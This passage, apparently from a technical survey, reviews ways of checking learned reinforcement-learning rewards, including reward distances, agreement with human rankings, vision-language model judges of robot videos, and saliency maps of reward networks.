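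Gleave and colleagues suggest that if a benchmark has no ground-truth reward, its creators can learn a reference reward from a large set of human data and use it to evaluate methods that learn from less. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the reference is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the reference, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. To use this bound, someone still has to establish how close the reference is to the true reward. Outside benchmarks, they suggest comparing learned rewards with each other and placing more trust in those that agree. This can help find outliers, but methods trained on the same biased feedback may share the same mistake.

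Every measure also needs data from situations where the learned reward might be wrong, as the Mirage reward shows. A practical approach is to combine steps from random, expert and partly trained policies with steps from any policy that has exploited an earlier version of the reward.

A distance also doesn't measure how easy a reward is to learn from, which matters when choosing a reward to train a robot. On Isaac Gym, policies trained on the evaluation measure did worse than those trained on the human-written rewards, even though the measure's distance from itself is zero by definition. In Bouncing Balls, the distance between the ground truth and its shaped version is zero, but policies trained on the shaped version had a higher return, 12.0 against 9.6.

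Judging by recent papers, few researchers who propose reward-learning methods use these distances. Gleave and colleagues encouraged them to report EPIC alongside policy results in 2020, but in 2025 Nyanhongo and colleagues still described training policies as the conventional way to compare rewards. Papers on the newer reward generators described earlier mainly report task scores, and *RoboReward* uses absolute error and success rates. The trajectory rankings in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* avoid policy training, but they are closer to correlating episode returns than to EPIC.

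The lack of a reference reward may explain this for work with real people and physical robots, but not for simulated benchmarks, where the ground-truth reward is already available for scoring. Reporting a distance there would take little extra work, although the results in Reacher suggest first checking the estimate against a shaped copy of the ground truth.

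## Checking rewards against human judgement and observed behaviour

In HumanoidBench's package task, a humanoid robot has to move a box to a target location. The benchmark records a success when the box is within 10 centimetres of the target, whether the robot pushed it gently or threw it, even though throwing could damage fragile contents. Task return, retraining tests and reward distances can't reveal this problem, because they all treat the benchmark's own reward or goal test as correct.

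Benchmark designers tend to reward what a simulator can measure easily, such as distance or speed. Gentleness is much harder to write as a formula, though most people recognise it when they see it. Some researchers therefore either test whether a reward ranks recorded episodes as a person would, or watch how policies trained on it behave. Because human viewing is slow, they often use a vision-language model to judge the behaviour instead.

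### Agreement with a person's rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for how well a reward function matches a person's rankings, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, or recorded episodes, and decides which is better or that they are equally good. The researcher then calculates each trajectory's return under the candidate reward and checks whether the returns put the pairs in the same order:

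$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

*P* is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and *Q* is the number they rank in opposite ways. *X*₀ is the number tied only under the reward, and *Y*₀ is the number tied only for the person. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. It gives 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

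Suppose a person ranks ten pairs. The reward ranks seven the same way and two the opposite way, and gives equal returns to both members of the last pair. The score is 5/√(10 × 9), or about 0.53. It would be 0.6 if the reward had ranked the tied pair correctly and 0.4 if it had ranked it wrongly.

The coefficient can also compare uncertain outcomes. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would prefer the parked car. The reward ranks the other five of the six pairs correctly, which gives a score of 0.67. The coefficient gives the misranked pair no extra weight, even though that pair determines whether the car should be on the road at all.

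Lowering the return for a crash to −91 would correct the mistake and raise the score to 1. A car that crashes on one trip in 20 would still have an expected return of about 5, so it would still rank above a parked car. A perfect score applies only to the behaviours that the person compared.

The coefficient needs no ground-truth reward, and multiplying the candidate reward by a positive number doesn't change it. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, for tasks that never end, potential shaping doesn't change it either, provided that the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. However, the coefficient depends on the discount factor. When the corridor robot gets a bonus for steps to the right, raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 makes shuttling back and forth more rewarding than docking. If someone wants the robot to dock, the coefficient for this pair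 would drop from 1 to −1.

The choice of trajectories matters as much for the coefficient as the coverage distribution does for a reward distance. Muslimani and colleagues recommend varied trajectories, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In a small gridworld, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. Errors are easier to miss in a larger environment. In PointMaze, the coefficient could miss the Mirage reward's flaw if no trajectory went near the spot where the reward is too high.

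### Choosing and tuning rewards with the score

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. Their task, Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a 4-by-4 grid with food and water in the corners. The agent is hungry at every step unless it ate on the previous one, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its score is the number of steps without hunger.

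Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners received a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from a task expert, and chose one reward function from each pair. Each participant worked under all three conditions in the table. A choice counted as correct if the chosen reward function trained better policies on average across three learning algorithms with various settings.

| Information about the rewards | Correct choices | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
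|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Six of the eleven people chose no better than chance when they saw only the reward functions, even though they work in the field and the task has few variables.

However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, which also determined which choices were correct. The study therefore shows that people can use the coefficient when the ranking is accurate. It doesn't test the less accurate rankings that people would make by watching the behaviour. A program that always picked the reward with the higher coefficient might have done as well as the participants.

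A sequel, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgements and a harder task. Eleven participants tuned the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. After every change, all the participants saw the returns that the new reward gave to both clips in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient.

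Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% of the time in the group without it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it depends on very few people. The group without the coefficient had five participants, and its mean of 20% and reported standard error of 20 points are possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If a second person's reward had worked that often, the group's average would have doubled.

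The group with the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload, but tuning was still laborious. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

### Training a reward to agree with people

To avoid manual tuning, the sequel trains the reward function to maximise the coefficient. A learning algorithm can't do this directly, because the coefficient changes only when a pair switches order and gives no indication of which small adjustment would help. Muslimani and colleagues replace the sudden switch with a smooth curve, which gives the loss

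$$L = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[y \tanh\left(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\right)\right].$$

Here *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, *y* is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second, and α sets the steepness of the curve.

The new loss, Soft-TAC, differs from the usual Bradley–Terry loss mainly in how it treats pairs where the current reward strongly disagrees with the human's choice. If α is 1 and the reward scores the trajectory the person rejected 5 points higher, the Bradley–Terry gradient is still at 99% of its maximum, while the Soft-TAC gradient is at 0.02%. The small gradient helps if the person clicked the wrong button, but is harmful if the person was right and the reward has a serious error.

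Random mistakes in the labels provably don't change the best solution if each label is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof applies as α grows without limit, but the curve then turns back into a sudden switch that an algorithm can't learn from, so the protection is only approximate in practice.

The two losses were compared on Lunar Lander and two standard control tasks, using human preferences. For Reacher and Hopper, six or seven people gave ratings, and a separate reward was trained for each person.

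| Task | Measure | Soft-TAC | Usual loss | Task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher | Return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper | Return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |

Soft-TAC did better on all three tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Both results on Hopper are close to the 1,000 points that a hopper gets for standing still throughout an episode. The learned rewards may have been poor, or the raters may have valued balance more than speed. We can't tell which from the return alone, but the raters could judge this from videos of the trained policies.

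In the sequel, Muslimani and colleagues also trained agents to drive aggressively or timidly in Gran Turismo 7. No single ground-truth reward could cover both styles, so they measured collisions, overtaking attempts, time off the track and finishing position. With Soft-TAC, the aggressive agents tried to overtake more often, collided more often and finished higher than the timid ones. But the researchers had used similar measurements to label the training examples, and they also used the measurements to choose which policies to evaluate. The experiment shows that the method can reproduce one definition of timid driving, though other people might define it differently.

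### Pushing, kicking and throwing a package

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system similar to *Eureka* except that it uses images of the trained robots' behaviour to guide its search for a reward. GPT-5 splits an instruction into subtasks and writes candidate rewards. RDA trains a policy on each candidate, and GPT-5 then looks at images from three episodes together with the reward values and scores every subtask as a failure, a partial success or a success. For the next round, GPT-5 revises the candidate with the best average score in response to the failures it found.

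In one round of the package task, the humanoid pushed the box with its torso instead of its hands. GPT-5 identified the problem and changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so the robot earns little for moving the box unless both hands are in contact with it. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right 0.1, the multiplier is 0.1, whereas the average would have been 0.45.

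The experiments covered 12 robot-arm tasks from ManiSkill and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench, with three random seeds each. The *Eureka* baseline used the same language model, instructions and computing budget, but received only numerical feedback. To measure alignment, GPT-4.1 rated five videos of each policy, four times each, on how well the behaviour followed the instruction. The ratings used a scale from 1 to 5 and were then rescaled to a maximum of 1.

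| Benchmark | Reward | Alignment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | Success signal only | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| | Human-designed | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| | *Eureka* | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| HumanoidBench | Human-designed | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| | *Eureka* | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On HumanoidBench, *Eureka* had a slightly higher success rate than RDA, but RDA had much higher alignment ratings. The difference was clearest on the package task, where RDA's policy reached full success early in the search but scored only 0.30 for alignment because the robot leaned on the box. By the end of the search, alignment had risen to 0.68 while success was still at 100%, so success rate could not have guided the improvement. *Eureka*'s policy, which threw the box, scored 0.28 for alignment.

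The comparison with human-designed rewards is less fair. HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own. Their instruction for the package task is to stand behind the box and keep in contact with it, but the benchmark's designers had not written their reward for that instruction. *Eureka* received the instruction, so its comparison with RDA doesn't have this problem.

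That comparison has a different weakness. RDA selects rewards using GPT-5's visual judgement, and the final score also comes from a model's visual judgement. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the final judge to reduce bias, but both models come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes. If GPT-5 mistakes a hand near the box for a hand on it, RDA can select a policy that exploits this error, and GPT-4.1 may approve the policy for the same reason. *Eureka* doesn't select policies by how they look, so any shared error would favour RDA.

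Both judges also receive only still images, 20 during the search and 50 in the final evaluation. If the images are evenly spaced over a 500-step episode, they are 25 and 10 steps apart, so either model could miss a brief kick.

The alignment scale is also unclear. Lee and colleagues describe dividing each rating by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, yet they report an alignment of 0.08 for the human-designed reward on the package task. Their evaluation includes no comparison with human raters, although one would have taken little work. Comparing RDA and *Eureka* on all four HumanoidBench tasks involves 120 videos, with five for each of three seeds, while the search for just one task takes 240 to 360 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

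### Gaits described in words

In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of evaluation that can be checked against one another. ROOT searches for rewards that produce a behaviour the user describes in words, such as a trot or a crab-like sideways crawl. It keeps a tree of all earlier rewards, videos and findings, so it can return to a promising reward when later changes make the behaviour worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the rewards and Gemini 3.1 Pro comments on the videos.

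Seven tasks covered the Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. The first evaluation calculates a score from the simulator's record of the robot's movements. For trotting and pacing, this score is

$$100 \times \text{survival} \times \text{speed} \times \text{foot contacts} \times \text{smoothness},$$

where each factor is at most 1. A trot requires diagonally opposite legs to move together, while a pace requires legs on the same side to do so. Multiplying the factors makes the score strict, since a robot with 0.95 on all four gets only 81.

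For the second evaluation, three other vision-language models rated posture and leg coordination from 1 to 5. Their input included videos from three angles and some facts from the simulator, such as whether the robot had fallen, but not the method that had produced each policy. In the third evaluation, which was also blind, people watched pairs of videos and chose the one that better matched the description.

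ROOT's average rating from the model panel was 4.14, compared with 3.56 for the best competing method. But the panel and the simulator sometimes disagreed sharply:

| Behaviour | Method | Panel rating | Score from the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| | Language2Reward | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| | LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |
| Crab-like crawl | ROOT | 4.44 | 47.7% |
| | Text2Reward | 2.72 | 65.2% |
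| HalfCheetah, running as fast as possible | ROOT | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| | LAPP | 4.33 | 3.42 |

Language2Reward and Text2Reward use language models to produce rewards from instructions, while LAPP learns a reward from a language model's preferences.

Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude from the trotting and pacing results that model ratings alone can't establish correct leg coordination. The results don't quite settle this, because the simulator's score is the product of four factors, and a robot that trots with perfect coordination but at the wrong speed would also score near zero. Reporting the factors separately would show whether the model ratings were wrong about leg coordination or another factor lowered the score.

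The HalfCheetah result is easier to interpret. The instruction was to run as fast as possible, and ROOT's policy was about twice as fast as LAPP's after accounting for survival, yet the panel gave them the same rating. The judges had scales for posture and coordination but none for speed, so speed was not part of their average rating.

The simulator's score can also be wrong. In the Ant tasks, it mostly measures which feet touch the ground together, and other methods scored higher than ROOT. But people preferred ROOT's videos to those of the competing methods taken together, which suggests that foot contacts are only part of what makes a crawl look like a crab's.

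This human preference was modest, at 51% to 63% across the three gaits that people compared. On the same gaits, the panel rated ROOT 0.7 to 1.5 points higher than the average competitor. Ratings and preferences are not on the same scale, but the human preferences seem to show a smaller difference than the models' ratings. The percentages leave out ties. For example, if ROOT won 38 comparisons out of 100, lost 22 and tied 40, the reported preference would be 63%.

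The three seeds behind each score from the simulator are repeated runs of one selected policy, not repeated searches.

ROOT also produced a trotting policy for a physical Go2. Force sensors in the feet showed that diagonally opposite legs landed together. Such a measurement can test one property of a behaviour without a ground-truth reward or a judge.

### How well model judges match people

The most relevant check on a model judge is to compare its judgements with people's judgements of the same videos. Ma and colleagues did this for Gran Turismo and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with one another. Results vary widely across studies of robot videos, many of which evaluate world models (learned simulators that generate video).

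*OSCAR* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether a robot had completed its task. On 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes, GPT-5 matched the human label 78 times. Errors at this rate can make policies look more alike than they are. If the judge mislabels 22% of successes and 22% of failures, policies that succeed 60% and 50% of the time will appear to succeed 55.6% and 50% of the time. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.6, so an experiment needs about three times as many episodes to detect it.

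Fine-tuning a judge on human scores can help. In *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a fine-tuned judge gave the same score as people to 88% of more than 5,000 videos and was rarely off by more than one level, but the correlation between its ranking and the human ranking was only 0.76. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) reports that its trained judge put 87.6% of video pairs in the same order as human annotators and matched them better than eight other models did. Those 1,225 pairs came from only 50 videos, so the figure is less certain than it would be with 1,225 independent pairs. A judge trained on one kind of robot video may also do worse on another, which matters because a search for rewards tends to produce unusual behaviour.

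Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) compared three open models on robot videos and kept the two that agreed most, although their agreement was only moderate. Two judges may agree because both are right or because both miss the same thing. Telling these cases apart requires labels from people or measurements of the robot.

Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. In *RoboWorM* (2026), two raters gave exactly the same score only 53.6% of the time for physical realism and 56.0% for consistency between camera views. Exact agreement is a strict test, since a difference of one level counts as a failure. Even so, a single rater's score contains a lot of noise, so a model that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong. Using several raters per video would reduce the noise and show where people actually disagree about what they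 want.

Comparing two videos avoids having to decide what a score of 4 means, but it requires many comparisons. Comparing every pair of six policies once on each of ten tasks takes 150 judgements. To reduce human effort, *R2S-Eval* (2026) uses a vision-language model as the judge. It hides which policy made each video and shows the two videos in random order, so that a judge that favours the first video doesn't consistently help one policy. It then combines the answers with a Bradley–Terry model.

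Judging during a search is more demanding for people than judging afterwards. An RDA search on a HumanoidBench task produces 120 episodes, from five rounds of eight candidates with three episodes each. A person could watch them all, but would have to be available after every round. It is therefore reasonable to have a model judge during the search and people judge the final policies, where there are far fewer videos and mistakes matter more.

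### Looking inside a reward network

Watching a policy reveals only the behaviour it learned. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined reward networks directly in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They argue that a goal may be easier to understand than the behaviour that achieves it, just as a visitor being driven to an airport knows the destination but may not be able to predict any of the turns.

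Their main tool was the saliency map, an image that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the network's output. For small images, they calculated how much a slight change to each pixel would alter the reward. In video games, they blurred one area of the screen at a time and recorded the effect. They then tested what the maps suggested by feeding the network artificial images.

In one gridworld, the agent gets a reward of 1 when it moves onto a goal block, hiding the block from view. The learned reward was accurate on ordinary episodes, but the saliency map showed that the network mostly ignored the image from before the move, which is needed to determine where the goal was. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network output a reward whenever no goal block was visible. When they removed the block from the image, the network output a reward close to 1, although the agent had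 not reached a goal.

This rule is wrong, but it didn't cause the expected failure. In a version with two goal blocks, the learned reward's values were far from the true ones, yet policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. Reaching one block still gave a reward of about 0, and the agent got slightly less everywhere else, so moving onto a block was the best choice. The rule would fail badly in a world where the agent could make the goal blocks vanish without reaching them.

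The video games produced a similar surprise. In Breakout, the learned reward depended mainly on the position of the ball, as one would hope. In Seaquest, it depended on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, so it would be natural to expect worse policies. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* reports these returns:

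| Game | Screen | True reward | Learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | With score | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| | Without score | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | With score | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| | Without score | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Compared with the control run on the true reward, the Seaquest reward did better without the display it relied on. Random variation between training runs may explain some of this, but the results show no sign of the collapse that the saliency map suggested. In Breakout, the map looked sensible, yet the policy earned only 39% as much as one trained on the true reward. Saliency maps can therefore suggest problems that don't occur and fail to reveal that a reward trains poor policies.

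Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat all changes in the output as equally important. A harmless rescaling can therefore look more important than a small change that swaps the best and second-best states, even though the swap can change the policy completely. They suggest combining saliency with a measure such as EPIC and warn that their methods could create a "false sense of security".

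Later work on saliency has mostly examined agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier uses of saliency as mainly exploratory and tries to make them more systematic, but it studies what agents attend to during training rather than what rewards depend on. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) explains rewards through alternative courses of behaviour, which brings the inspection closer to the choices an agent faces. It also lists methods that make the reward itself easier to read, such as learning it as a decision tree or replacing it with a simpler equivalent.

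When a learned reward depends on few enough variables, researchers can inspect it by plotting it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) did this for a robot arm learning a feature that depends on how close it is to a laptop. The researchers first taught the feature only by correcting the arm's movements, in an ambiguous scene that also contained a cup. Every model they tested learned high values around the starting positions of the laptop and cup, and none linked the feature to the laptop itself. A policy trained on such a reward could behave correctly as long as nobody moved the laptop, and its return would not reveal the error.
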